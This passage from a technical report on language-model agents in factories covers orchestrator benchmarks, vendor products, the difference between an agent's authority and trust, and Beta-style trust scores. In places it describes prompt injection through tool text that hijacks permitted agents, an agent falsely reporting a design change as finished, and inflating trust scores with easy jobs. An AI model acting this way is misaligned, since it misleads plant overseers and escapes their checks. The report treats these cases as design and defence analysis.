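Ten runs are enough to detect the large differences. If the orchestrator and the single agent were equally good at the conveyor fault, a gap as wide as ten successes against four would occur in only about one in a hundred experiments. The single agent's 40 percent and the peer-to-peer design's 50 percent differ by one run, which could easily be due to chance.

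Which design wins overall depends on which faults the researchers included. The gap between the averages of 87 and 93 percent is six runs out of 90, and challenge 7 accounts for all of it. Without that challenge, the orchestrator would lead with 95 percent, against 93.75 for the peer-to-peer design and 92.5 for the single agent. A plant where conveyors jam every week and parts are rarely defective would probably do better with the orchestrator.

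Ten runs also can't establish the reliability that factories need. A system that fails one order in ten would still complete all ten runs about 35 percent of the time. The perfect scores on normal production are encouraging, but the operators of a plant that makes hundreds of parts a day would want thousands of trials before relying on them. The recorded figures also have at least one oddity, since a successful orchestrator run on challenge 6 used 32 tool calls, although the paper gives 36 as the minimum.

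Retrying is easy in simulation, where a recycling module can take wooden blocks off a plate and the agents can start again. If the milling cell had repeated the loop in challenge 7, every pass would have scrapped another steel blank. Köhle and colleagues acknowledge that real equipment would add sensor noise and communication delays, and that they haven't tested larger factories. They used a fairly small model, and a stronger one might recognise the pattern of defects sooner, but these results don't show whether it would.

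### Testbeds and physical lines

*Adaptive task planning and coordination in multi-agent manufacturing systems* (2026), from Lim and Kovalenko's group at Pennsylvania State University, deals with products that nobody has modelled. The machines work normally, whereas Köhle and colleagues gave their agents unfamiliar faults on products they already knew. In most multi-agent systems, programmers define each machine's capabilities at the start, and the system can't handle a request that doesn't fit those definitions. Here a product agent uses a language model to interpret the new requirement, retrieves manufacturing knowledge while the system is running, and looks for machines whose capabilities match.

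The group tested this in three case studies of increasing complexity on an assembly task board, a testbed on which machines assemble small parts. They report that the system turned unforeseen requirements into operations that the machines could execute, found capabilities as it ran, and made better use of the equipment. The case studies show that the approach can work, but they don't give a failure rate to compare with the ten-run figures from Munich.

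*AssemPlanner* (2026) came closer to a real production line. When a company sets up assembly of a new product, several specialists normally have to break down the work, design the process and configure the equipment. *AssemPlanner* gives this planning to a group of language-model agents, which start from a description in ordinary language. The paper validates the system on a physical, reconfigurable assembly line, with a pressure valve as the product. This is good evidence that a language model's plan can work on real hardware. However, planning an assembly in advance is easier to supervise than choosing each machine's next action during production, because an engineer has time to read the plan.

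A few recent systems have also returned to negotiation. *A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor* (2024) has one agent that invites bids and others that submit them, much like the contract net, except that the agents exchange information in natural language. Its authors expect this to make the system cheaper to modify, since nobody has to reprogram a message format. Köhle and colleagues describe it as running on a physical shop floor. Henkel and colleagues found negotiation in only three of their 88 publications, whereas it was among the more common abilities of earlier industrial agents.

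Physical tests are also rare in related research. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) examined nine studies that combine language models with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error. Eight used only simulations. The ninth used small tabletop robots, on a task that isn't a manufacturing benchmark.

### What companies have put into factories

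Vendors now sell or preview products that they say orchestrate factory agents. They use "orchestrate" for several kinds of work, and most of the products stop well short of commanding a machine tool.

The most common use is investigation. NVIDIA (2026) offers the Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design for a "factory manager agent" that runs on top of a plant's existing systems and coordinates specialist agents. In its worked example, an optical inspection machine on a circuit board assembly line raises an alert. A visual inspection agent checks again, another agent arranges for a robot to carry the board to rework, and a third looks for the cause. The result is a report with evidence and a recommended correction. Developers who use the blueprint choose which decisions need an operator's review.

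That example includes one physical action, transporting the board, but NVIDIA demonstrated the transport agent with its robot simulator. In November the blueprint was still available only through an early-access programme.

When NVIDIA announced the blueprint in Taipei in June, it called Foxconn, Pegatron, Advantech and Wistron the first manufacturers to deploy such agents, though in the same announcement it described Foxconn and Pegatron as still building theirs. Foxconn's system runs alongside live production and gives managers answers and action plans. Foxconn projects that the system will improve the time needed to find root causes by 80 percent and labour productivity by 15 percent. Robotics and Automation News (2026) also reported these figures as projections. Foxconn and its supplier NVIDIA published them together, and no independent measurement supports them yet.

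NVIDIA describes agents that help schedule production at the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, which makes over a thousand products a year. When a rush order arrives, the agents run simulations that weigh cost, existing orders, supplies and the set-up of the lines, so a planner doesn't have to query each system by hand. NVIDIA says this can save up to 20 percent of costs but doesn't give the baseline. The agents affect which job runs next, while conventional systems still run the job.

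Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Conductor mainly helps engineers. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories* that a user types an engineering task in ordinary language, and the software links the agents and tools that the task needs. At launch in October, Rockwell planned to connect it to its programs for writing controller code, emulating controllers, simulating equipment and building operator screens. Its agents can still influence a machine, because the code they help to write may end up in a controller. But engineers can test that code on a simulated machine first, which they can't do when an agent issues live commands.

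In June, Rockwell launched another product with a confusingly similar name, FactoryTalk Orchestration (Rockwell Automation, 2026). It is meant to coordinate the flow of material and production processes, which is much closer to running a plant. In a release that CIMdata republished, Rockwell credits it with "autonomous operations" at its factory in Twinsburg, Ohio, and with halving the space needed for handling material. DaimlerChrysler's bidding workpieces showed 25 years ago that this sort of work doesn't require a language model, so it would be a mistake to count Twinsburg as evidence for language-model orchestrators.

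Advantech is the clearest case of direct command among NVIDIA's customers. NVIDIA reports that a factory manager agent directs specialist agents for lighting and for heating, ventilation and air conditioning to manage energy in Advantech's own factories. Advantech expects to use 10 percent less energy. Lights and air conditioning are a sensible place to start because they respond slowly, and a wrong setting usually makes people uncomfortable long before it damages anything, whereas a wrong feed rate can break a tool in a moment.

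### How far agents will run plants

Zhang (2026) argues in *Agent Manufacturing* that earlier waves of automation took over physical work and routine decisions but left people to coordinate production by interpreting what a customer wants, rescheduling after a breakdown, or settling a conflict between cost and delivery time. In Zhang's view, agents built on large general-purpose models are the first technology of the right type to take over that work. Zhang calls a factory "Agent Manufacturing" when reasoning by such agents is its main means of coordination.

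Most of the products above don't meet the definition. It requires agents that accept open-ended goals, make long plans, use tools and machines, negotiate, and remember earlier jobs, and people must be able to override and audit them. A production management system that translates typed requests into actions from a fixed menu doesn't qualify. The Munich factory would be a partial case at most, since its researchers wrote the workflow into the agents' instructions.

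Zhang contrasts "thin" with "thick" autonomy. A bidder in a contract net has thin autonomy because it can only bid or stay silent. An agent with thick autonomy can also change the rules of the auction. If two jobs need the same press, for example, it might propose splitting one of them across two machines, even though no message format provides for this. Zhang thinks factories will need thick autonomy because they make more variants in smaller batches, with less predictable supplies and energy prices. Paying people to coordinate this gets expensive, and fixed workflows break when conditions change.

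TechTarget instead expects "more coordination than control" in the near future, with agents deciding what needs attention, which technician to send, which spare part to order and when to ask a person. Factories already have controllers that run machines dependably, and access to stock levels and maintenance records gives an agent more information but doesn't justify letting it run the plant. TechTarget cites a 2026 study of industrial companies in which unpredictable outputs, missing qualification standards and the difficulty of verification held back production use. It says fuller autonomy might still come where work is repetitive, risks are limited and data are reliable.

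The two sides agree about the current state of the technology more than their language suggests. Zhang says it isn't ready for unsupervised use. One robot-control model Zhang cites succeeds at about 60 percent of simple grasping tasks and can misplace an object by more than two centimetres. Zhang also concedes that larger language models may never be enough. Zhang wants people to keep setting goals and auditing decisions however capable the agents become, because somebody has to be accountable.

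On current evidence, TechTarget's position is the stronger one for the next few years. The deployed systems mostly investigate, advise and schedule. Henkel and colleagues found the same pattern in research, where planning made up about 36 percent of the purposes of older industrial agents but under 7 percent for agents built on large models. Their search ended in September 2025, so it misses the past year's work, but nothing in the vendors' announcements contradicts the pattern.

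The harder disagreement is about safety. Designers of older multi-agent systems kept them safe largely by limiting what the agents could say and do, and Zhang argues that this won't work for agents that can rewrite the rules. The tool filter in the Munich experiment suggests a compromise. The model could reason without restriction about why a plate hadn't moved, but it could act only through a short list of skills. A plant can test each skill in advance, but not every order in which an agent might call them.

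Köhle and colleagues also propose a more cautious arrangement, in which agents write the production sequence, test it in simulation and hand it to an engineer for approval. The factory then runs a fixed program, which is much easier to check. But this arrangement gives up the ability to react to a silent fault during production, which was the best reason for using a language model there.

"Coordination" can affect a machine more directly than the word implies, as the energy agent's power limit does in the milling cell. An orchestrator that only routes work has similar influence when it chooses which agent's proposal the machine will follow. A plant therefore has to decide what each agent may do, even if it never allows an agent to drive a spindle.

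## Authority and trust are different properties of an agent

Authority is what the plant permits an agent to read, request or command, and on whose behalf. Trust is the justified expectation that an agent will do a given kind of task correctly under given conditions. Giving an agent permission to change a machine setting doesn't show that the agent will change it well. A plant can change an agent's authority in a minute by editing its permissions, but it must observe and test the agent to find out whether the agent is reliable.

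Computer security has often used authority as a stand-in for trust. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the security of language-model agents, describes the traditional assumption that a program with a valid login and the right permissions will behave predictably. That was reasonable for programs with fixed code, but the text a language-model agent reads can change what it does with its permissions, even when the permissions stay the same.

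*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats trust as a stance one agent takes towards another, and trustworthiness as what justifies that stance. This report's definition of trust includes the justification, so an engineer's good feeling about an agent isn't enough to count as trust.

### Four cases from the milling cell

The milling cell can produce every combination of the two properties. The details in this table are invented.

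| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | The scheduling agent calls the robot's load skill, as it has done correctly thousands of times | The builder's agent nearly always proposes a good feed rate for steel, but may not write it to the controller |
| **Unreliable** | The energy agent may lower the power limit, but a badly installed meter now shows it twice the true load | The scheduling agent tries to set a feed rate without access to vibration or tool wear |

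A record of good proposals doesn't give the builder's agent the authority to write the feed rate. Before allowing that, the plant also has to decide who pays for a broken tool and whether a connection from another company should reach the controller at all, and it can't settle either question by seeing more good proposals.

The energy agent's fault is harder to notice because the agent has the right permission and no software rejects its commands, so the cell keeps slowing down for no good reason.

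Shi and colleagues want permissions to follow trust more closely. In their scheme, the system compares trust in the agent with the harm an action could do, then allows the action, refers it to a person or refuses it. This makes good sense for taking authority away. For example, the plant could suspend the energy agent's permission until someone fixes the meter. Using the scheme to grant new authority is riskier, since somebody at the plant has to answer for that decision.

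### What trust consists of

Trust has four parts. Competence is the ability to do the task well. Integrity means nobody has altered the agent or taken it over. Verified identity means the plant has confirmed which agent it is dealing with. Honesty in reporting means the agent's reports match what happened, including any failures, so an agent can fall short of it without intending to deceive.

An agent can be competent and lack integrity. Suppose somebody hides an instruction in the tool catalogue that the process agent consults. The agent is still as good at choosing feed rates, but it may now choose them for somebody else's purpose. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) cites two sets of tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which text returned by a tool hijacked agents that already held useful permissions. It is more ordinary for an agent to keep its integrity but lack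 competence. This happens if nobody has tampered with the process agent, but the plant starts cutting titanium and the agent has only dealt with steel.

A verified identity doesn't guarantee integrity either. If an attacker takes over the builder's server, requests from there still carry the builder's valid certificate. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide from five US government bodies, notes that attackers have compromised vendors' software updates and exploited the remote access that plants give to vendors. Conversely, an unaltered agent may share a maintenance account with three technicians, and then the plant can't tell which of them sent a request.

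Honest reporting is also distinct from competence. An agent that often fails but reports every failure is still useful, because the orchestrator can give the task to another agent. A skilled agent that reports success too readily may do more damage. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that redesigns a battery's cooling plate to have wider channels. The design program reports that it has saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. If the agent relies on that message and reports the change as finished, its report is false. The paper therefore requires a separate comparison of the design before and after the change.

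He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, divide trust differently, grading each message on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. They point out that language-model agents tend to treat all incoming messages alike. The six criteria may work well for agents that mainly talk to one another, but they leave out too much for a machine. The builder's agent could propose 900 millimetres per minute, score well on all six, and still be wrong about the steel brackets.

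The evidence for trusting an agent also depends on where the agent comes from. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an organisation that runs all its own agents knows them directly, and organisations that work together can rely on a shared agreement. In an open setting, organisations have neither and can only infer trustworthiness from behaviour, which is easy to manipulate. The milling cell has its own scheduling agent and a contract with the machine's builder, so it has much better evidence than a plant that hires an unknown agent over the internet.

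### Why trust belongs to a task

Suppose the process agent has proposed feed rates for 200 steel jobs and 10 aluminium jobs, and the finish was good on 190 of the steel jobs and 4 of the aluminium ones. Its overall success rate is 92 percent, but that figure is badly misleading for the next aluminium job because the agent's success rate on aluminium is only 40 percent. How far to trust the agent therefore depends on the material.

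Other conditions, such as a worn tool or a failed vibration sensor, also matter. In Wang and colleagues' account, an agent's claim to a capability can expire or not match the task, even when the agent's identity is valid.

A plant will never collect enough evidence to judge an agent on every combination of material, tool and sensor, so experience with steel is better than nothing when the agent first meets a similar alloy. Some parts of trust carry over more readily than others. Competence varies from task to task, but if somebody has taken over the process agent, the plant should doubt everything it does, including jobs it has done well a hundred times.

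### How plants grant authority today

Plants mostly grant authority through accounts, roles and network boundaries. The OPC Foundation's *Roles*, a chapter of the OPC UA specification, separates authentication, which establishes who a client is, from authorization, which determines what the client may do. When an agent connects, the server assigns it roles based on the user, the application and the address it connected through. The server lists what each role may do with each variable or method. It gives the client the combined permissions of all its roles and refuses everything else.

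In the specification's worked example, a user called Joe may write a machine's set point from an approved operator station but not from a generic program. A user called Root, who has the supervisor role, cannot write the set point at all. Root may disable the device, but only through a connection made on the server's own computer. A senior user's authority therefore does not always include everything a junior user may do.

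The milling machine could give the energy agent a role that lets it write only the power limit. But the permission would cover any value of that variable, so the agent could set the limit to 14 kilowatts or to 2. OPC UA also has a standard role called TrustedApplication. A server assigns it to any software that has an accepted certificate and uses a signed connection, but this is not evidence that the software does its job well. Roles, like OPC UA's other security measures, are optional under the OPC Foundation's specification.

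Network boundaries add a coarser limit. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and connects the zones through controlled links called conduits. The milling machine and the robot could form one zone. The builder's agent would reach them only through a conduit that ends at a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the single entry point for remote access. For diagnostic data, the plant could install a data diode, hardware that lets information out and nothing in, but the builder's proposals would then need another route into the plant. CISA warns that boundaries can also fail because networks are misconfigured or rules let too much through.

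Least privilege is the principle that each user or program should hold only the permissions its work requires. The builder's agent needs diagnostic data and a way to propose settings, so it should not have access to the order book. The principle also limits how long access lasts. CISA recommends granting powerful access only when someone needs it and for a limited period, and says operators often do this already by confining vendors' remote connections to maintenance windows. CISA also calls emergency access non-negotiable. If the login server fails while the tool is chattering, the operator must still be able to stop the cut.

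*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST, sets out the further principle that a request gets no special treatment for coming from inside the network. In NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022), the system evaluates each access request using the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of its device, and the sensitivity of the resource. The name is confusing here because a plant can run a strict zero-trust network and still have excellent reasons to trust the process agent with steel.

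Zero trust is hard to apply on a shop floor. According to CISA, most plant networks lack authentication and encryption, and copying office network methods unchanged is neither reasonable nor feasible. A plant can put a gateway in front of an old controller to check requests for it. The plant should also keep its network zones. *Zero Trust in OT*, from the security vendor Nozomi Networks, says that ISA published a paper in 2024 on reaching zero-trust goals with the IEC 62443 standards, so zero trust and zones seem compatible.

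### What an approved request leaves open

Suppose the energy agent lowers the milling machine's power limit while the tool is cutting deep into a bracket. The agent's certificate is valid, its role includes changing the power limit, its message uses an approved conduit, and it holds no permission it doesn't need. The request also passes a zero-trust check. The machine may still stall and ruin the part, because whether the request is wise depends on the cut in progress, and none of these checks covers that.

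*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* notes that people usually delegate an objective, which doesn't mean they have approved every action an agent might choose to reach it. Site managers who told the energy agent to keep the load down probably didn't mean for it to interrupt a cut.

Shi and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that fixed permissions can't govern language-model agents at all. They prove that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. They use an agent that runs another program and does something forbidden only if that program finishes. Predicting what such an agent will do would require predicting, for every possible program, whether it finishes, which is known to be impossible.

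The proof seems right, but its conclusion is too strong for a factory. An OPC UA server can refuse an attempt by the builder's agent to write the feed rate, so it doesn't have to predict whether the agent will try. The serious gap is in actions the agent has permission to take, which the server will not block.

### An overnight update, a shared model and a mistaken operator

Suppose the builder replaces the model inside its agent overnight. The agent keeps the same name, certificate and permissions. Nobody has attacked it, so its integrity is intact, and the builder is still answerable for it. But the plant's evidence that the agent is competent comes from the old model. Wang and colleagues would require revalidation, since past success doesn't establish that a capability still applies after an upgrade. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) leaves open the broader question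 of what counts as the same agent over time when agents can be updated or modify themselves.

After an update, the plant can run the new version on recorded jobs and compare its proposals with the old ones before any of them reach the machine. This is better than discarding the agent's whole record after every update, which would keep the plant from building up much evidence and give the builder a reason to delay security fixes. CISA already asks plants to put changes through formal engineering, safety and operational reviews. But the builder runs its agent remotely, so the plant may not find out about an update unless the contract requires notice. An agent can also become less competent without an update. In its earlier guidance on AI, CISA warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate.

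Now suppose the process agent and the builder's agent turn out to run on the same language model. They remain separate for the purposes of authority, with different owners, certificates and permissions. Nor does trust in one pass to the other, because only the process agent has the inspection results. What suffers is the value of their agreement. If each proposes a bad feed rate in 10 cases out of 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in about 1 case. If all the errors come from a flaw in the shared model, both will be wrong in 10. (These numbers are invented.)

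Wang and colleagues make the same point about engineering reports, which two agents can each produce from the same faulty input. Proof of identity doesn't help much with this. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found, in a benchmark of software tasks, that proving agents' identities genuine did not make the one orchestrator model tested safer. Across a wider set of models, a risky response remained the preferred one in 24.0 percent of tasks after a correction from the same model family, compared with 3.3 percent after a correction from another family. A plant that wants a real second opinion on a feed rate should get it from a different kind of evidence, such as a test cut.

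The operator is the reverse of the builder's agent. The operator may change any setting at the panel. Suppose the operator hears the tool chattering, decides that the feed is too slow and turns it up, but the process agent's data show that this is a mistake. The process agent should put a warning on the panel, with its reasons, and leave the setting alone, because being right about the feed rate gives it no authority over the operator.

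Following this rule will sometimes ruin a bracket. The alternative is worse, because an agent that may overrule people whenever it calculates that they are wrong has no real limit on its authority, and it will sometimes be wrong itself. For example, the operator may have heard something that no sensor measures. To limit the damage a tired operator can do, the plant can set a maximum feed rate in the controller beforehand, and that limit should apply to the agents as well.

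## Estimating trust from an agent's record

An orchestrator can use an agent's past results on one kind of task to calculate a trust score, which estimates how likely the agent is to do the next task of that kind correctly. The calculation is simple, but collecting useful results is harder, and no record of practical length can reveal very rare failures.

### The Beta estimate

The obvious score is the share of tasks that went well, but it works badly for short records. An agent with one good job behind it would score 100 percent and outrank an agent with 190 good jobs out of 200. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a correction for online marketplaces, where buyers deal with sellers they have never met. It starts both counts at 1 instead of 0:

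a = successes + 1

b = failures + 1

score = a / (a + b)

An agent with no history scores 0.5, and one with seven good results and one bad result scores 8/10 = 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the counts. The score is the mean of this distribution. The two extra counts, one good and one bad, are the prior, meaning what the plant assumes before it has any evidence.

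Suppose the process agent has its earlier record of 190 good steel jobs out of 200, and the plant has tried only eight of the builder's agent's proposals on steel, all with good results. (These numbers are invented.)

| Agent, on steel | Good | Bad | Share good | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process agent | 190 | 10 | 95% | 191/202 = 0.946 | 0.016 |
| Builder's agent | 8 | 0 | 100% | 9/10 = 0.900 | 0.090 |

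The process agent has the higher score despite its ten failures, but the two curves imply a 39 percent chance that the builder's agent is better. An orchestrator that stores only the scores loses this information, so it should store both counts.

### Letting old evidence fade

Agents change, and so do the machines and materials they work with. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, g, between 0 and 1. The orchestrator multiplies its counts of successes and failures by g before it adds each new result. It adds the prior only when it calculates the score. With g = 0.9, a result from ten jobs ago counts about a third as much as a new one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

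In the paper's example, an agent has 25 good results and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score is 0.5, even though its last 25 results were all bad. With forgetting set at g = 0.9, the same formula gives 0.14.

Forgetting also limits how much evidence the score can contain. The weights of all past results add up to 1 + g + g² + …, which never exceeds 1/(1 − g). This limit is equivalent to 10 tasks for g = 0.9 and 100 tasks for g = 0.99, so a flawless agent can't score above 11/12 (about 0.92) or 101/102 (about 0.99), respectively. If a plant requires a score of 0.995 for unsupervised work, no agent can qualify with either value of g.

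### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For example, an agent that has completed 300 tasks without a failure may still fail once in every 100. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without complications.

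The plant needs about 300,000 tasks without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. A hypothetical cell that makes 300 parts a day would take 1,000 working days, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 tasks. The tasks must also resemble the future ones, so a few hundred thousand identical brackets are poor evidence of how the agent will handle titanium. Safety functions have to meet failure rates of this order or lower, which is one reason not to base them on an agent's record.

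The upper bound is a poor estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations, out of caution, can lead to worse decisions. After 300 clean jobs the bound is 1 percent, but the Beta estimate of the failure rate is 1/302, or 0.33 percent. An orchestrator that planned for 1 percent scrap would probably pay for too much inspection. The article adds that priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. If both counts start at 0.5 instead of 1, the estimate halves to 0.17 percent. It recommends putting real knowledge into the prior, such as how similar agents have performed.

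Forgetting makes rare failures even harder to find. With g = 0.99, the score covers about 100 tasks, so even a perfect record can only bound the failure rate at about 3 percent. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of completing any 100 without a failure. To cover 300,000 tasks, g would have to be 0.9999967, and the score would then take years to show that the agent had got worse. A plant can avoid this problem by keeping both a fading score to detect changes and a permanent log of serious failures.

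### New agents and borrowed evidence

A new agent scores 0.5 however good it is. If the orchestrator always chooses the agent with the highest score, the new agent never gets a job, so it can't build a record. The plant can first let it propose settings for past jobs from its records, then give it low-stakes work that a person inspects.

The plant can also use reports from others. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) combines a requester's own results with other people's reports, on the grounds that this is more robust than any single estimate, especially one from the agent that wants the job. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar with language-model agents, and gives second-hand reports a lower weight so that they can't overwhelm direct evidence. Suppose another factory reports 90 good jobs and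 10 bad ones for the builder's agent, and the plant counts each as a tenth of a job. The agent's record becomes 17 good and 1 bad. Its score stays at 0.90, but the standard deviation falls from 0.09 to 0.07.

In online marketplaces, a seller with a bad record can also return under a new name. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, cite a proof that a broad class of reputation systems can never fully resist an attacker who creates many identities. But a factory has contracts with its suppliers, so it can attach part of an agent's record to the supplier so that renaming the agent gains nothing.

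Xia and Wang also studied borrowing within an agent's own record, where results on one skill count partly towards a related skill. They used 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone apps. One agent was best at phone tasks, another at payments and a third at music. Separate scores for each skill beat a single overall score when the agents were specialised, direct evidence was scarce and the skills were related. The gain on real agents was small, and giving borrowed results more than about a tenth of their full weight added little accuracy.

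Borrowing was also easy to exploit. An agent with one success on an easy skill and no record on the target skill could be chosen over better agents. The average gap in true competence between the chosen agent and the best one rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula divides borrowed successes by borrowed tasks, so the weight cancels out and lowering it doesn't help. With a weight of 0.1, for example, one good aluminium job gives an agent with no titanium record a titanium score of (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1.

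Adding the Beta prior would lower this score to 1.1/2.1 = 0.52. But 1,000 easy successes at the same weight would still produce 101/102 = 0.99, so the prior only increases the number of easy successes the trick requires. Xia and Wang's best defence is to borrow no evidence for an agent that has no direct evidence on the target skill. They found that this limits the damage, though an attacker can get past it with more effort. A plant should probably adopt the rule even if it expects no attackers, since a supplier that demonstrates its agent on easy jobs can inflate the score in the same way.

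### Easy jobs and rising stakes

Easy jobs can inflate an agent's trust score. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each result by the value of the transaction, so that a long run of trivial successes has little effect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes credentials for particular contexts instead of a single reputation, because an agent with a high overall reputation may still not meet the requirements of a high-stakes task.

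Splitting the record by context leaves fewer results in each part, so it helps to account for difficulty as well. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) compares each robot's performance with the performance expected from its capability and the task's complexity, and adjusts trust by the difference. The scheme gives more complex tasks to trusted robots, so if it counted only successes, a good robot would lose trust by getting harder work.

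An agent may also do well until the stakes rise. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other and making honest sales. An industrial agent can fail in this way without intending fraud. A scheduling agent, for example, may have an excellent record only because it has never had to handle a rush order during a breakdown.

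The best protection is to limit what an agent can do with a good score. The plant can cap the harm that any one action may do, whatever the agent's record, and have a person or another program check expensive requests. It should also choose carefully what goes into the score. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), the main score uses only verified results, and the agent's own claims are counted separately and given less weight. The score combines success, speed, cost and audit results because a single measure is easier to game.

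### Updates and unclear causes

After a supplier updates an agent's model, the plant can rerun recorded jobs and also shrink the agent's counts of good and bad results. If it keeps a tenth of the process agent's record, 190 good and 10 bad results become 19 and 1. The score drops only from 0.946 to 0.91, but the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.06, and new results move the score quickly. The plant has to judge how far to shrink the counts, but a minor security fix calls for a smaller cut than a new model.

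It can also be unclear which agent caused a result. A bracket may come out rough because of a bad feed rate, a worn tool, a faulty blank or a poor clamp. Jøsang and Ismail allow a result to count as partly good and partly bad. This is a reasonable way to record doubt, but it doesn't identify the cause. To check whether the feed rate was at fault, the plant needs to make a test cut that changes only the feed rate.

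Proposals that the machine never carries out are also hard to judge. If the machine runs at the process agent's 700 millimetres per minute and the part is fine, nobody learns whether the builder's 900 would also have worked. Most of the evidence is therefore about the agent that already gets most of the jobs. Occasional low-risk trials of the other agent's proposals would correct this, though a few brackets would be scrapped.

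### Agents that fail together

Scoring agents separately doesn't show whether they fail on the same jobs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. A plant that buys only the most accurate models may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

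Voting among models doesn't reliably correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

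Buying agents with different models only partly reduces the errors they make together, because some tasks are hard for all of them. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), this shared difficulty alone predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as there would be if the agents erred independently. Mixing models removed only the additional joint errors that came from using copies of the same model.

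*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes shared failures with a single correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and close to 1 when agents nearly always err together. A standard statistical formula gives the average of n equally correlated estimates the worth of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five agents with ρ = 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones.

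Before relying on a second agent's opinion, a plant can use recorded jobs to measure how often the two agents make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran every model five times on each question and paired each run of one model with each run of another. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it counted how often both runs gave the same wrong answer. To apply this measure to feed rates, the plant would first have to define "the same wrong answer", for example as two proposals that would both overload the tool.

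### Scoring each message

All the scores so far depend on the results of finished tasks. He and colleagues instead try to judge a message before anyone acts on it, using their six criteria. They assembled more than 20,000 sample messages, each of which broke at most one criterion. A language model processes the message, and small statistical models use its attention weights, which determine how much the language model draws on each part of the text, to estimate whether the message breaks a criterion. The check takes about 0.4 seconds per message.

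He and colleagues tested the method on small groups of agents that answered physics, mathematics, programming and general questions while an attacker interfered. It caught between 77 and 90 percent of the malicious messages. It also flagged 7 to 10 percent of messages when there was no attack and the group had answered correctly. One attack intercepted messages to make the group refuse its task. With four fully connected agents on physics questions, the method cut this attack's success rate from 94.6 to 23.5 percent.

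The method is weakest at judging factual accuracy. With a single threshold, it wrongly flagged 33 percent of the messages that contained no factual error, so He and colleagues send doubtful cases to another model with web search. Web search would be little help in checking a feed rate.

The system built by He and colleagues keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent that has more than 80 percent of its messages flagged over its latest 20 queries. In their tests, this rule caught every compromised agent and removed no honest ones. However, an agent that corrupted one message in five would stay far below the limit. They argue that the system would also expose agents that behave well at first, but they didn't test any such agents.

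### A memory of who is good at what

*Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) keeps a more detailed record. It stores how well each agent has done on different kinds of task, giving older results less weight. A separate table stores which agents tend to be right or wrong together. A central language model uses both to decide whose answer to accept.

The researchers trained the system on 2,963 tasks and tested it on 2,685 others, covering mathematics, questions about retrieved documents, and programming. Three small models supplied the answers. The researchers simulated a change in reliability by swapping two models' answers in cases where the usually best model was right and the other was wrong. They compared the system with a plain Beta score that had one value per agent and g = 0.9. The ranges in this table cover five central models.

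| Method | No swaps | 50% of eligible cases swapped | 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta score | 51.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Central model without memory | 61.0–67.2% | 52.9–68.9% | 46.2–71.0% |
| Central model with memory | 63.9–72.8% | 56.4–66.0% | 69.2–77.0% |
| Always the agent that was best overall | 55.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% |

Without swaps, the Beta score did worse than choosing the same agent every time, probably because it was based on only about ten tasks from a shuffled mix of subjects. A fairer comparison would give each agent a separate Beta score for each subject and a longer memory. There is some evidence that this would improve its results considerably. On a further set of benchmarks, using the best agent for each one, chosen in hindsight, gave 60.8 percent, and the central models with memory reached 59.9 to 61.3 percent.

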